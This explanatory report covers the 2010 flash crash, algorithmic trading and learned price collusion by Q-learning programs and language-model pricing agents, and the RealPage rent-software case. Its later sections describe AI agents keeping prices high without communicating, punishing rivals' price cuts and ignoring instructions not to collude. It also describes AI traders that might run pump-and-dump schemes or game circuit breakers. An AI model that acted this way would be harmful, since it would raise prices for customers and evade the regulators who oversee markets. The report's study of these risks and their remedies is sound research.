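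This finding shows that high-frequency traders did not panic, but their normal behaviour may still have made the crash worse. Kirilenko and colleagues found that, on ordinary days, these traders tended to buy just before a price rose and sell just before it fell. They initiated about 34% of purchases at the best available price, but 58% of the last 100 contracts bought before that price rose. This pattern is consistent with fast traders accepting slower traders' offers before the slower traders can update them. This costs the slower traders a little in a calm market, but in a falling market it adds selling just when buyers are disappearing.

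Kirilenko and colleagues do not claim to have shown causation, since holdings and prices affect each other. Their study also does not independently confirm the official account, because they had all worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors, and the regulators drew part of that account from an early version of the paper.

Aldrich and colleagues used different data, the full record of orders waiting in the E-mini market, including those that never led to a trade. They too found that an unsettled market and the large sale were enough to explain the crash. In their simulation, the chance of a crash depends on the ratio of fast traders who accept other people's offers to long-term investors, so the risk grows when long-term investors leave, even if the fast traders don't change their behavior.

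Aldrich and colleagues also found a problem in the data feeds. As the crash began, reports of some SPY trades started to arrive late, so traders saw increasingly outdated prices. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the feed began to label the reports as late, and the recovery started almost immediately. Traders may have withdrawn because they could not trust the data and returned once they knew which prices were old. The delay may instead have been only a symptom of heavy trading. Aldrich and colleagues call their evidence preliminary, and the regulators' staff did not think data delays were the primary cause of the crash.

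### What Navinder Sarao intended

In April 2015 British police arrested Navinder Sarao, a London trader, at the request of the US Department of Justice. He had been "spoofing", or placing orders he intended to cancel before they traded. Large orders to sell make other traders think the price is about to fall. If they react by selling, the spoofer can buy cheaply, cancel the false orders and sell when the price recovers.

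The CFTC claimed that Sarao had "directly contributed" to the crash, according to Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters*. If so, a person deliberately pushing the price down caused part of the fall.

Aldrich and colleagues tested this claim. They found that sell orders had piled up in the hour before the crash, but only at prices well above the market, where nobody was about to trade. On the sample days they studied, imbalances between buy and sell orders that far from the current price had almost no relationship with later price changes. They concluded that Sarao's orders were "highly unlikely" to have caused the crash, and that he could not have foreseen it even if they had. They could not rule out that some programs monitored those distant orders and stopped trading because of them.

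Sarao pleaded guilty on 9 November 2016 and settled the CFTC's civil case eight days later, according to National Law Review's *Flash Crash Derivatives Trader Navinder Singh Sarao Settles Spoofing Case*. He admitted making at least $12.8 million from the years-long scheme, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Navinder Singh Sarao*. In January 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) said only that his trades "may have contributed" to the crash.

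Sarao's guilty plea establishes that he meant to deceive other traders. It doesn't settle how far his orders moved the price that afternoon, and it isn't evidence that he wanted a crash. His method depended on small price movements that he could trade on and repeat the next day. Waddell & Reed said it had not intentionally disrupted the markets. On the available evidence, nobody chose the crash, though people did choose a protective sale, a limit on holdings and a fraud.

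### The quantitative funds of August 2007

Funds that own the same assets can also cause a crash, even if none of them uses a rule as crude as the 9% one. In the second week of August 2007, many hedge funds that picked shares with statistical models suffered severe losses over a few days, although the broad market moved much less. The economists Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo proposed that one or more large funds had sold their holdings quickly, lowering the prices of shares that similar funds also held, and that those funds then sold to limit their own losses. They inferred this from hedge-fund returns and a simulated trading strategy, because the funds' trading records were private.

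Borrowing strengthens such a loop. A hypothetical fund has $10 million of its own money and borrows $70 million to hold $80 million of shares. It aims to keep its holdings at eight times its own money. If the shares fall by 2%, the fund loses $1.6 million and has $8.4 million left, which supports only $67.2 million of shares. Its holdings are now worth $78.4 million, so it sells $11.2 million of shares, equal to 14% of its original holdings.

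A fund that keeps its holdings at L times its own money sells about L − 1 percent of its shares for every 1% fall in price. Suppose several funds hold the same shares at L = 8, so that a 1% fall leads each to sell about 7% of its holdings, and their combined sales lower the price by another 0.5%. The loop gain is then 0.5, and an initial fall of 2% becomes 4%. If more funds adopt the same strategy and the impact doubles, the gain reaches 1.

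Each fund can calculate its own borrowing, but it cannot see how many others hold the same shares. Two funds that build their models separately may still choose similar portfolios because they learn from the same price history. Machine learning could increase this overlap if many firms train similar models on similar data, or reduce it by helping funds find strategies their rivals have missed.

### Traders that learn to hold back

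A trading program that learns can discover strategies that nobody wrote down, including ones that depend on how other programs react. *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, a paper by the Princeton economist Markus Brunnermeier (2026) for the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City's Jackson Hole symposium, discusses research on whether such programs can coordinate without communicating.

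In this invented example, two programs learn that a share priced at $100 is worth $110. Every 1,000 shares they buy raises the price by $1, and both pay the final price.

| What the two programs do | Final price | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| Compete: each buys about 3,333 shares | $106.67 | About $11,100 each |
| Hold back: each buys 2,500 shares | $105.00 | $12,500 each |
| One buys 3,750 while the other buys 2,500 | $106.25 | About $14,100 for the first, $9,400 for the second |

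Both programs earn more if they hold back, but each could gain about $1,600 by suddenly buying more. If the other program then competes in every later round, the first earns about $1,400 less per round and is worse off after two rounds. Programs that have learned to react this way can keep holding back without exchanging messages. They can also learn to hold back by mistake. If a program's boldest trades coincide with bad luck early in training, it may stop trying them, and a rival that makes the same error helps keep both programs' profits high.

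The economists Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji studied this problem in simulated markets, where trading programs that learned by trial and error earned more than they would have under competition. Brunnermeier cites their work in warning that programs that coordinate in this way could also run "pump-and-dump" schemes, which push a price up and then sell to latecomers. This is easiest in thinly traded markets, where small orders move the price. If many programs each did a small part of the buying, none would stand out as the manipulator.

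Brunnermeier reports that, in a study by Anand and colleagues (2025), Q-learning programs coordinated more than large language models did. Q-learning keeps a score for each possible action in each situation and adjusts it according to the reward that follows. The language models behaved less predictably and differed more from one another. This is only partly reassuring, because their unpredictability makes it hard for them to coordinate but also hard for everyone else to understand what they are doing.

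Brunnermeier suggests changing the market so that programs find it harder to detect and punish a rival that stops coordinating. One option is frequent batch auctions, which collect orders for a short time and execute them all at one price. He also suggests requiring firms to use varied types of program. Because this kind of coordination leaves no messages as evidence, he raises the possibility of judging firms by results and making them prove they did not collude. That would be a drastic change, because prices can look coordinated when competitors are only reacting to the same news.

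All of this is still some distance from evidence about real markets. *Agentic Trading* counts 80 studies, up to the end of September 2026, that tested the orders of trading agents built on language models in backtests, simulations, benchmarks or live markets. Only 47 of them reported how they accounted for transaction costs. A backtest replays old prices, and old prices do not move when the agent buys. It can estimate whether a strategy would have made money, but it leaves out the feedback from the agent's own trades, which is what caused the trouble in 2010. (Learned coordination among retailers has a larger literature of its own.)

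### Prices that outsiders cannot read

Coordination also changes what other people can infer from a price. In the invented example, the competing programs move the price two-thirds of the way to the true value, while the ones that hold back move it only halfway. Somebody who sees a rise of $5 and believes the programs are competing will conclude that the share is worth $107.50, when it is worth $110. To learn from a price, an investor needs some idea of how other traders turn what they know into orders.

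Brunnermeier defines asymmetric understanding as a situation in which one party can anticipate the other's responses, while the other's best model of the first is systematically wrong. He illustrates this with the 2016 match between the Go champion Lee Sedol and the program AlphaGo. AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game looked like a mistake to professional commentators until they worked out its purpose. Erratic play alone does not meet the definition, because the program must also be able to anticipate its opponent's responses.

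If such programs dominated trading, people could no longer infer the information behind a price. A sudden fall might come from bad news, a fault, or a manoeuvre that no human could recognise. People are reluctant to buy a share when they cannot tell whether it has become cheap, so their buying would no longer slow price falls, and some would leave the market.

Brunnermeier presents this as an extreme scenario to prepare for. He calls his policy ideas speculative and expects the benefits of AI in finance to outweigh the risks. He doesn't measure whether prices have become harder to read.

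The flash crash offers some support for one step of the argument. The share-trading firms withdrew when they could not tell whether prices reflected bad data or a disaster, and their withdrawal made the prices even less meaningful. Fixed rules were enough to produce this confusion, which lasted for minutes. The scenario requires similar confusion to last much longer, or to recur often enough that people stop waiting for it to pass.

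A stronger reason for doubt is that markets have always hidden most traders' reasoning. Buyers and sellers of E-minis do not know one another's names. Hayek's users of tin can respond sensibly to a higher price without knowing why it has risen, as long as tin has become scarcer. Outsiders can also learn from experience that a certain kind of price move usually signals a certain kind of news, even if they cannot explain individual trades.

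Brunnermeier has a reply to this in his own example of aspirin. Doctors relied on it for about seventy years before anyone explained how it worked, because its effects were stable and did not change when people studied it. Trading programs adapt, and one that profits from misleading people can profit by breaking any pattern they trust. The disagreement is therefore about how stable the behaviour of learning traders will be. It matters little that nobody can read their code if their effect on prices remains regular, but experience stops being a guide if they keep changing how they trade in response to what outsiders have learned. Researchers could test this by checking whether the usual relationship between news and price movements weakens as learning programs do more of the trading.

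### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker is a rule that stops trading after a large price move. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's circuit breaker, which paused the E-mini, targeted stop orders. These are instructions to sell automatically if the price falls to a chosen level. In a thin market, one stop order can push the price down far enough to trigger the next. The circuit breaker paused trading when a chain of these orders would have moved the price by more than 6 index points, about 0.6% at the time.

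During the five-second pause, traders could place, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place. Kirilenko and colleagues explain that the exchange then reopened with an auction that matched the waiting orders at a single starting price. The pause breaks the loop by stopping sellers from chasing the last remaining buy orders downwards and by letting new buy orders gather before anyone can trade against them.

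The recovery began almost as soon as the pause ended and continued even though the fund company's program was selling faster than before. This is good circumstantial evidence that the pause helped, but it comes from a single pause in one market, and nobody can observe what would have happened without it. The data feed began to label late prices at about the same time, and Aldrich and colleagues could not determine which of the two changes brought buyers back. They also considered that the pause might have been needed to clear the data problem but could not have ended the crash alone.

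Individual share-trading firms made matters worse the same afternoon by pausing their own programs. The exchange's pause in E-mini trading stopped buyers and sellers together, but the firms' pauses removed offers to buy while other people's orders to sell kept arriving. Each firm's decision was prudent, but a market can run out of buyers if enough firms pause at once.

In response, the SEC and the exchanges introduced circuit breakers for individual shares on a trial basis. If a share's price moved by 10% within five minutes, trading in it stopped for five minutes across all American markets. The trial started in June 2010 with the companies in the S&P 500, and the SEC extended it that September. Regulators also considered "limit up/limit down" rules, which forbid trades outside a price band but let trading continue within it. Such a rule would have prevented the one-cent trades in Accenture,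 which were cancelled afterwards.

The main objection to trading halts is that traders can see them coming. Suppose a share has fallen by 8% and trading stops at 10%. An owner who needs cash that day may sell immediately in case they can't later. If enough owners do the same, their selling pushes the price down to the limit, and the halt happens because people expected it. Economists call this the magnet effect, and it is a small case of performative prediction.

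Brunnermeier thinks that circuit breakers have been useful against flash crashes, but he expects trading programs that learn to exploit them. A program might sell earlier than a person would as the limit approaches, trigger a halt on purpose to trap its rivals, or prepare its orders for the reopening auction. An exchange could make this harder by keeping the limit secret or varying it at random, but traders would then face more uncertainty. In 2010 they did not know which trades the exchanges would cancel, and the regulators found that this kind of uncertainty can make firms less willing to offer to buy and sell.

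He also argues that a halt gives people time to regain a shared understanding of events. The five-second pause in the E-mini market cannot have done this, because it was too short for people to investigate anything. If the pause helped, it probably did so by letting buy orders collect and giving programs time to reset. Those benefits might remain in a market that people don't understand, but a halt long enough for investigation would be much less useful if the investigators could not interpret what they found.

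A "kill switch" that turns off AI traders would be riskier. A program may be holding one position to offset the risk of another, and an abrupt shutdown would leave it with only one of the two. It would also remove many of the market's buyers. In the three days before the flash crash, high-frequency traders and market makers together accounted for about 45% of E-mini volume.

### Separate markets

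Brunnermeier prefers to divide trading in advance into two markets, one for slow, simple orders and another for the fast orders of AI traders. If the fast market failed, people could keep trading in the slow one, so a regulator could switch off the fast market without stopping all trading. Traders in the slow market would also keep skills that could otherwise disappear. He compares the idea to watertight compartments in a ship.

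On ordinary days, splitting trading between a fast and a slow market leaves each with fewer buyers and sellers, so a large order moves the price further. If most trading moved to the fast market, the slow one might also have too few buyers to serve as a refuge when many sellers switched to it during a crash.

E-minis and shares traded in separate markets during the flash crash, but the fall spread from one to the other within a few minutes because arbitrageurs traded in both. Keeping two markets apart would therefore require a rule against trading across them, or at least a delay. But arbitrageurs were also among the main buyers of E-minis that afternoon. Kirilenko and colleagues found that arbitrageurs absorbed most of the gap between long-term sellers and long-term buyers. Arbitrageurs may have been able to do this only because they were selling shares at the same time. A barrier would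 have protected shares from the fund company's order, but it would have left the E-mini market with fewer buyers and probably a deeper crash.

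## Pricing algorithms that learn to keep prices high

Retailers' pricing programs can learn not to undercut rivals, much as the simulated traders learned to hold back. When competitors keep prices high without any agreement or communication, economists call it tacit collusion. The resulting price is supracompetitive, meaning higher than the one independent competitors would settle on. Competition law mainly targets agreements, so it may not cover programs that arrive at high prices on their own.

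Most of the evidence comes from simulated markets, where researchers can replay a price cut as often as they like but have to assume how customers behave. A large study also examined real petrol stations, but the researchers could not see the stations' software.

### How Q-learning works

A Q-learning program keeps a table of scores, with one row for each situation it can be in and one column for each price it can charge. Each score estimates the total profit from charging that price in that situation and choosing well afterwards. The program usually charges the price with the highest score, but it sometimes picks one at random, because it can only learn about prices it tries.

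After each round, the program updates one score:

new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (profit this round + δ × best score in the next situation)

The learning rate, α, sets how far a single experience moves the score. The discount factor, δ, sets how much future profit counts compared with profit now.

In this invented example, α is 0.15 and δ is 0.95. A program earns $100 a round by keeping its price high, which would be worth 100/(1 − 0.95), or $2,000, if it continued forever. The score for cutting the price is $2,005, so the program cuts. It earns $120 that round, but in the situation that follows, its rival usually cuts too and the best score is only $1,920. The new score for cutting is 0.85 × 2,005 + 0.15 × (120 + 0.95 × 1,920), or about $1,996. Keeping the price high now has the better score, although nobody told the program that rivals retaliate.

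### Two sellers in a simulated market

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues had two competing Q-learning programs set prices. Each program priced a product that cost $1 to make (the original model has no currency). The two products were similar but not identical, so the cheaper one attracted more customers, but not all of them. Some people bought neither.

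Both programs set their prices at the same time, choosing from 15 prices that run from just below the competitive level to just above the monopoly level. They remember only the two prices from the previous round, which gives 15 × 15, or 225, possible situations. Each program has to learn a score for every price in every situation, or 3,375 scores.

At first the programs choose almost entirely at random. In the main experiment, the chance of a random choice is still 67% after 100,000 rounds, and it falls to 2% after a million. A session ends once neither program's strategy has changed for 100,000 rounds. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions and measured the outcome on a scale from competition to monopoly:

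Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

Δ is 0 when the sellers earn what they would under competition, and 1 when they earn as much as if one company owned both. Under the model's demand formula, with 1,000 potential customers, each seller earns about $223 a round at the competitive price of $1.47 and $337 at the monopoly price of $1.93. If both charge $1.78, each earns $323, so Δ is a little under 0.9. Customers then pay 21% more than they would under competition.

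In the main experiment, Δ averaged 0.85. It stayed between 0.70 and 0.90 when Calvano and colleagues tried 10,000 combinations of the learning rate and how quickly random choices become rarer.

### What happens after a price cut

High profits alone don't prove collusion, because each program might have failed to learn that cutting its own price would raise its profits. Calvano and colleagues therefore forced one program to cut its price for a single round, then let both programs return to the strategies they had learned.

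Suppose both sellers charge $1.78 and the researchers force seller A to cut its price to $1.58. The next-round prices below are based on the average reactions that Calvano and colleagues report, and the profits are calculated from their demand formula, again for 1,000 potential customers.

| Round | A's price | B's price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | $1.78 | $1.78 | $323 | $323 |
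| Forced cut | $1.58 | $1.78 | $355 | $214 |
| Next round | $1.55 | $1.54 | $249 | $255 |

A gains $32 from the cut, then loses $74 in the next round. If B had kept its price at $1.78, A could have kept undercutting it and earned $355 every round. Prices usually take another few rounds to climb back, so A's losses continue. On average, a program that cut its price from $1.78 lowered its total discounted profit by 3–4%. Across the main experiment, price cuts were unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

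Economists call B's reaction punishment, meaning a response that makes undercutting unprofitable. When the researchers forced A's price down only slightly, to $1.74, both programs went to about $1.55 in the next round, well below the price that had set off the reaction. This means B wasn't just copying A. A system drifting back to its resting point also would not normally move further away first.

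In terms of loop gain, this loop damps disturbances. It returns prices to where they were, but that level is a high one.

Calvano and colleagues also tested cases where punishment could not work. Programs with no memory of past prices cannot react to a cut, and their profits were only slightly above the competitive level. Programs that gave little weight to future profits did not keep prices high either. With δ at 0.35, Δ was 0.16, of which 0.12 could have come from rounding the competitive price up to the next price on the list. In about half of the main experiment's sessions, each program had found a best possible reply to the other, and the average loss from imperfect replies was 0.2%.

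### German petrol stations

Germany publishes petrol prices, so researchers can track them and pricing programs can monitor rivals. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) used these data in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* to study pricing software that became widely available in 2017. Harrington (2024) notes that many German stations adopted software from a2i Systems.

There was no public list of the stations that used such software, so Assad and colleagues had to infer it. Clark and Ershov (2023), in a summary also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, explain that they looked for sudden changes in four kinds of behaviour:

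- how many times a day a station changed its price
- how quickly it reacted to rivals' price changes
- how it responded to shocks in the price of crude oil
- how it responded to local weather

They found the week when each behaviour changed most sharply at each station. They counted a station as having adopted the software if at least two of these changes fell within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations met this test, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017, when the software was coming onto the market.

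Stations that adopt new software may differ from those that don't. For instance, a station might buy it because its business is growing, and its margins might have risen anyway. Assad and colleagues therefore used the share of each brand's stations that had adopted, because headquarters may subsidise new technology, which makes a station more likely to adopt for reasons unrelated to its local market. The method would fail if brands changed something else that raised margins at the same time.

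Adoption raised margins by about 15% on average, but only at stations with local competitors. Where two or three stations competed, margins rose only if all of them adopted. Clark and Ershov put the increase at almost 40% in markets where every station adopted, compared with markets where none did. The following year, MSI (2024), a marketing research institute, gave the figure as 30% in its description of a talk by Ershov.

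These percentages refer to margins, and prices rise by much less. If a station earned 10 cents a litre on petrol that sold for €1.40, a 40% higher margin would add 4 cents, or about 3% of the price.

The pattern fits weaker competition better than improved forecasting, because software that only predicted demand more accurately should also have helped stations with no local competitors. Stations in fully adopting markets also became more likely to respond immediately to a rival's price cut with their own, but no more likely to follow a price rise. The faster reactions are partly a result of the method, which used reaction speed as one of four signs of adoption. But this does not explain the difference between cuts and rises, which resembles the punishment in the simulation.

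It is still unclear how the software produced this. Assad and colleagues could not tell whether neighbouring stations used the same program. If they did, its supplier could have linked their prices without any program learning to punish. Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by the brands or software firms involved.

### Language models as pricing managers

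A language model starts with far more knowledge than a table of scores, since its training text includes economics textbooks. In 2024 Fish and colleagues had GPT-4 agents set prices for the two sellers in Calvano and colleagues' market, an experiment described in Lee's *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026). The researchers told each agent to maximise its long-run profit. Over 300 rounds, the agents saw recent prices and the short plans and insights they had written for themselves. They soon reached prices above the competitive level without communicating. Apparently harmless changes in the wording of the instructions affected how high prices went. The agents expressed concern about price wars in their written plans.

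Later experiments with other models also produced high prices, but not in every case. Lee tested the cheapest models from four providers in a market with four sellers, running each combination 20 times for 200 rounds. When all four sellers used the same model, Δ was 0.79 for Claude, 0.72 for Gemini and 0.24 for DeepSeek. GPT sellers gained nothing, because their prices drifted above the monopoly level and drove customers away. Lee set reasoning to the lowest level each provider allowed, so this ranking may not hold for the same companies' stronger models.

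In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) used DeepSeek-R1, an openly available reasoning model, and varied how similar the sellers were. They made a seller "myopic" by instructing it to maximise profit over a shorter horizon.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient language models | 22% |
| One patient, one myopic | 10% |
| One with less access to its rival's past prices | 7% |
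| One language model, one Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| One language model, one Q-learning program that has stopped learning | 2% |
| A larger and a smaller language model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient language models | 36% |
| Four patient language models | 11% |
| Five patient language models | 3% |

Some of these differences weaken the effect because they make punishment less likely. Retaliation does little to deter a seller that ignores future profits, and a seller that cannot see its rival's past prices may not notice a cut. A difference in model size does not make sellers ignore future profits or prevent them from seeing past prices. In the mixed-size pair, the larger model set a high price first and the smaller one followed.

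Lee's mixed markets were, on average, no less collusive than uniform ones, which suggests that variety doesn't always protect customers. Adding Gemini, which opened with the highest prices, made a mixed market more collusive than its models were in uniform markets, while adding Claude, which followed rivals' price cuts, made it less so. Only the market with one seller using each model was significantly less collusive than the average uniform market.

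The sellers that raised prices did not benefit most from the increase. In mixed markets, DeepSeek earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. Gemini kept its price high while its competitors charged a few cents less and won more customers. Once prices had settled, Gemini responded to only about one in five new undercuts. A regulator that penalised whichever seller first raised its price would therefore miss the sellers that gained most.

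### Whether language models punish price cuts

Fish and colleagues inferred that the agents punished each other's price cuts, partly from correlations between one agent's price and its rival's earlier price, and partly from what the agents wrote. Neither kind of evidence is conclusive, because even a firm that cares only about current profit responds to a rival's price cut with a smaller cut of its own, and a language model's written reasoning may not reflect what determines its choices.

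Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, adapted the forced price cut to language models. They copied a running market, forced one seller to cut its price in the copy, and compared its rival's prices in the two versions. Both versions used the same random numbers, as far as the software allowed. If an 18-cent cut made the rival's price in the next round 18 cents lower than in the original, the response was 1, a full match. In this market, a seller maximising only its current profit would have a response of about 0.3 to 0.4.

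The test confirmed the earlier finding about Q-learning. When a rival cut its price, the Q-learning programs responded with a cut 1.3 times as large, and undercutting them lost money. Language models that had only instructions, with no extra training, rarely punished price cuts. Tran and Yu found that one of nine such pricing agents, GPT-5.2, did punish them. It matched a 10% cut almost exactly, but only two of its eight sessions ended in an outcome resembling a cartel, a group of sellers that share monopoly profits.

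Many of the high prices came from simple rules. Tran and Yu exposed these rules by multiplying every amount of money in the market by ten. A seller that understood the market would also multiply its price by ten. One model had learned to charge its cost plus about $0.50, close to the competitive markup of $0.47. When its cost rose to $10, the competitive price became about $14.70, but the model charged $10.50. Its earlier price had looked competitive only because the fixed markup happened to suit the original scale.

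### What training adds

Tran and Yu also trained small language models on the pricing game. Their method makes a choice more likely when it earns more than other attempts in the same group. The results depended on which rival the model faced in training.

| Training rival | What the model learned | Response to a price cut |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | A fixed markup, near the competitive price | About 0 |
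| A seller that copies the model's last price | To keep prices near the monopoly level | 0 |
| A seller that keeps undercutting | To match each cut | 1 |

The last two rows can lead to identical profits. A pair of models trained against the copying seller and a pair trained against the undercutting seller can both reach a Δ of 0.96 when they play against their own copies. The first pair keeps prices high only because neither seller tries cutting its price, even though a cut would be profitable. In the second pair, a seller that makes a large enough cut loses money, although only four of the nine training runs produced a pair that could deter a 10% cut.

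Even the matching sellers cannot deter small cuts. Profit changes very little near the monopoly price, so both sellers lose almost nothing when they end up charging slightly less. The seller that cuts first gains extra customers for one round, and this gain is larger than what it loses once the other seller matches its price. A price war, with cuts deeper than the original one, would be a stronger deterrent. None of the language models learned to start one by itself, because they rarely tried it. When Tran and Yu forced price wars into training, the models learned to use them, but in three of four runs they did so mostly in situations similar to those in which they had been forced to.

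This helps explain why Calvano and colleagues' programs learned to punish undercutting by playing one another and the language models didn't. Q-learning tries every price at random, so each program repeatedly encounters undercutting and learns its consequences. A language model playing its own copy rarely encounters systematic undercutting. Tran and Yu trained only small models, and larger ones might try a wider range of responses.

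### Do the simulations apply to real shops?

Q-learning is slow. At typical settings, Calvano and colleagues' programs took an average of 850,000 rounds to settle. A shop that changed its price every five minutes would need about eight years to complete that many rounds, and in that time costs, products and rivals would change. Calvano and colleagues reply that profits start to rise long before the programs settle, and that companies could train them in a simulation before using them.

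They tested part of this reply by matching trained programs with new partners. Δ fell from 0.85 to about 0.20, so most of what a program had learned applied only to its old partner. Δ then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original training time, which is still months at five minutes a round. The objection about speed applies less to language models, which reach high prices within a few dozen rounds, but the evidence of punishment is also weakest for them.

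The result may also depend on the choice of algorithm. Asker and colleagues, whose work Lee summarises, found that prices can become competitive if a program also learns from the profits it would have earned at prices it did not charge. Calvano and colleagues tried 10,000 combinations, but these were all versions of one algorithm, so they don't rule this out. But companies choose their own software, and if two designs are equally easy to use and one earns more by keeping prices high, they have a reason to prefer it, whether or not they know why it earns more.

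More sellers usually make collusion harder. With Q-learning, Δ fell from 0.85 with two sellers to 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four. In Keppo and colleagues' experiments, prices with five language models were only 3% above the competitive level. But in Lee's Claude and Gemini markets, four sellers could still keep most of the monopoly gain, so no fixed number of sellers guarantees that customers are safe. Many real markets are small. Drivers may have only two or three petrol stations nearby, and the German study found its largest effects in markets of that size.

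The market Calvano and colleagues simulated is also much more stable than a real one. When a third seller entered and left at random, Δ fell below 0.6, punishment became mild and many price cuts were profitable. They did not test lasting changes in one seller's costs that were hidden from its rival. A shop that cuts its price because its supplier has become cheaper looks the same to its rival as one trying to win customers, and a program that punishes both would start pointless price wars.

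### Genuine and spurious collusion

Economists disagree most about whether these programs collude at all. Abada and Lambin, and separately den Boer and colleagues, argued that prices can look collusive because the programs stopped exploring too early. Banchio and Mantegazza traced similar outcomes to the learning rule. In an older example that Calvano and colleagues discuss, Waltman and Kaymak found in 2008 that Q-learning sellers restricted output, and so raised prices, even more when they had no memory and no concern for the future. Those sellers could not have punished each other, so something else must have kept prices high.

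The cause may be a mistake that trading programs can also make after early bad luck. A seller's algorithm gives up on low prices because, each time it tried one, its rival happened to charge even less.

Calvano and colleagues' reply rests on the controls and forced price cuts described above. Their programs priced almost competitively when they had no memory of past prices or gave no weight to future profits. They also responded to price cuts in ways that made the cuts unprofitable, and their strategies were close to the best possible responses to each other. This is strong evidence of genuine collusion in their market, but it doesn't automatically extend to other algorithms or even other markets. Tran and Yu found that Q-learning traders held back their orders almost as much as a cartel would, yet did not react when a rival traded more aggressively.

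Keppo and colleagues question whether the distinction should matter to a regulator, since high prices harm customers whatever causes them, and nobody can verify how human executives coordinate either. That is a good argument for measuring prices first, but the cause affects how long high prices are likely to last and what would fix them. If prices are high by mistake, a competitor with better software can profit by undercutting them, and customers may benefit without a regulator's help. The same competitor would learn not to cut prices if the other programs punished cuts effectively.

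For most language models tested so far, mistakes and simple rules explain the high prices better than punishment does. The German evidence is harder to interpret. The immediate price cuts look like punishment, but nobody has been able to test this by making a station cut its price and observing how its neighbours' software responds.

### Remedies tested in simulation

A regulator with access to the software could run that test. Calvano and colleagues suggest that agencies and courts demand a copy of a suspect program and test it in a simulation of the industry. Human managers could never be tested this way. Clark and Ershov suggest testing programs before companies use them and flagging any whose responses to price cuts keep prices high. Such tests would have caught the Q-learning programs but not a program with a fixed high markup, which never responds to price cuts. They could also flag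 a shop for matching a competitor's sale, which is often ordinary competition.

Another remedy is to require firms to use different algorithms, as Brunnermeier suggested for trading. Keppo and colleagues' results support this when a language model competes with a Q-learning program, but not when it competes with a smaller language model. Lee's results suggest that using models from different companies is not enough either, because the effect depends on which models compete. A regulator would need to know how specific programs interact, which could change with every new version.

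Regulators could also limit access to competitors' past prices. When Keppo and colleagues limited this access for one of two sellers, the price rise fell from 22% to 7%. Such a limit has a drawback in markets like German petrol, where customers use the same public prices to find the cheapest station.

An online platform can also change how much a seller earns by cutting its price. Keppo and colleagues cite research by Johnson and colleagues on "price-directed prominence", in which a platform displays cheaper products more prominently. Calvano and colleagues' demand formula can illustrate an extreme version, in which customers see only the cheaper of two products. If both sellers charge $1.78 and one cuts its price to $1.74, the cut would normally raise its profit in that round by about $13 for every 1,000 potential customers, compared with about $224 under the platform's rule.

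Showing customers only the cheapest product makes undercutting far more tempting, but it also makes punishment more severe, because a rival can respond with an even lower price and take every customer. Calvano and colleagues found that Δ stayed above 0.77 even when the two products were perfect substitutes, so customers had no reason to pay more for either. A platform rule would have to reward the first price cut without equally rewarding retaliation. Showing one product would also leave some customers without the one they prefer.

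Telling language models not to collude has had mixed results. Keppo and colleagues found that agents using GPT-5-mini responded to such instructions. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), whose study Lee describes, found that a ban in the instructions did not reduce collusion between pairs of models choosing how much to produce, but outside enforcement did. This would make sense if the agents put profit first, because only a penalty makes collusion less profitable.

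Enforcement is much easier in a simulation because the researchers wrote the demand formula and can calculate the competitive price exactly. A regulator looking at two petrol stations would have to estimate that price from costs and local demand, and if the estimate were too low, the regulator would penalise stations for covering their costs.

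## Rent-setting software and the RealPage case

RealPage, a software company in Richardson, Texas, recommends rents to landlords across the United States. Retailers' pricing programs can learn to keep prices high without exchanging data, but RealPage's software used private lease records from its customers to recommend rents to competing landlords. The US Justice Department sued the company in August 2024, alleging that this arrangement broke competition law. RealPage denies wrongdoing and settled with the department before trial.

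### From one lease to the next recommended rent

The department restated its complaint in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) on Willow Bridge, a Dallas company that manages over 240,000 apartments and homes. By the department's account, the software worked like this:

1. Landlords record rental applications, new leases, renewals and expected vacancies in property-management software, such as RealPage's OneSite.
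2. RealPage collects these records daily from landlords who compete with one another. The records show how many tenants have renewed, on what terms and at what rent.
3. A RealPage product called AI Revenue Management (AIRM) uses the records to recommend a rent for each floor plan.
4. The landlord's staff review the recommendations every day, set rents and decide on discounts, such as a free month.
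5. Prospective tenants sign a lease or look elsewhere. The new leases and the remaining vacancies then enter the records behind later recommendations.

Landlords do not have to follow the recommendations (Rico, 2025, *Deal emerges from antitrust lawsuit that alleged landlords used pricing software*). But the Justice Department also objected to features that pushed rents in one direction. In the settlement, RealPage agreed to remove or redesign features that limited price decreases or aligned pricing between competing users, according to REBusinessOnline's *Justice Department, RealPage Settle Lawsuit Over Use of Revenue Management Software*.

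A limit on rent cuts can push rents up over time when the software uses accepted rents as data. Suppose an apartment rents for $2,000, and stronger demand adds $100 every spring while weaker demand takes $100 away every autumn. Without a limit, the rent rises to $2,100 and returns to $2,000. If the software never recommends a cut of more than $40, the rent falls only to $2,060. If the next spring's calculation starts from that figure, the rent rises to $2,160 and then falls to $2,120.

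Demand stays the same, but the rent rises by $60 a year because the loop passes on increases in full and decreases only in part. The rent cannot keep rising forever, because eventually too many apartments would stand empty.

### RealPage's account

RealPage's lawyer, Stephen Weissman, said the private data were aggregated and anonymised. He said using them had led to lower rents and fewer vacancies, because tenants typically pay less than the advertised rent.

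Suppose a landlord advertises an apartment at $2,000 a month but gives a new tenant one month free on a 12-month lease. The tenant pays $22,000 over the year, or about $1,833 a month. A program that uses lease data takes $1,833 as the going rate, and may recommend a lower rent for the building next door than a program that uses only the advertised $2,000.

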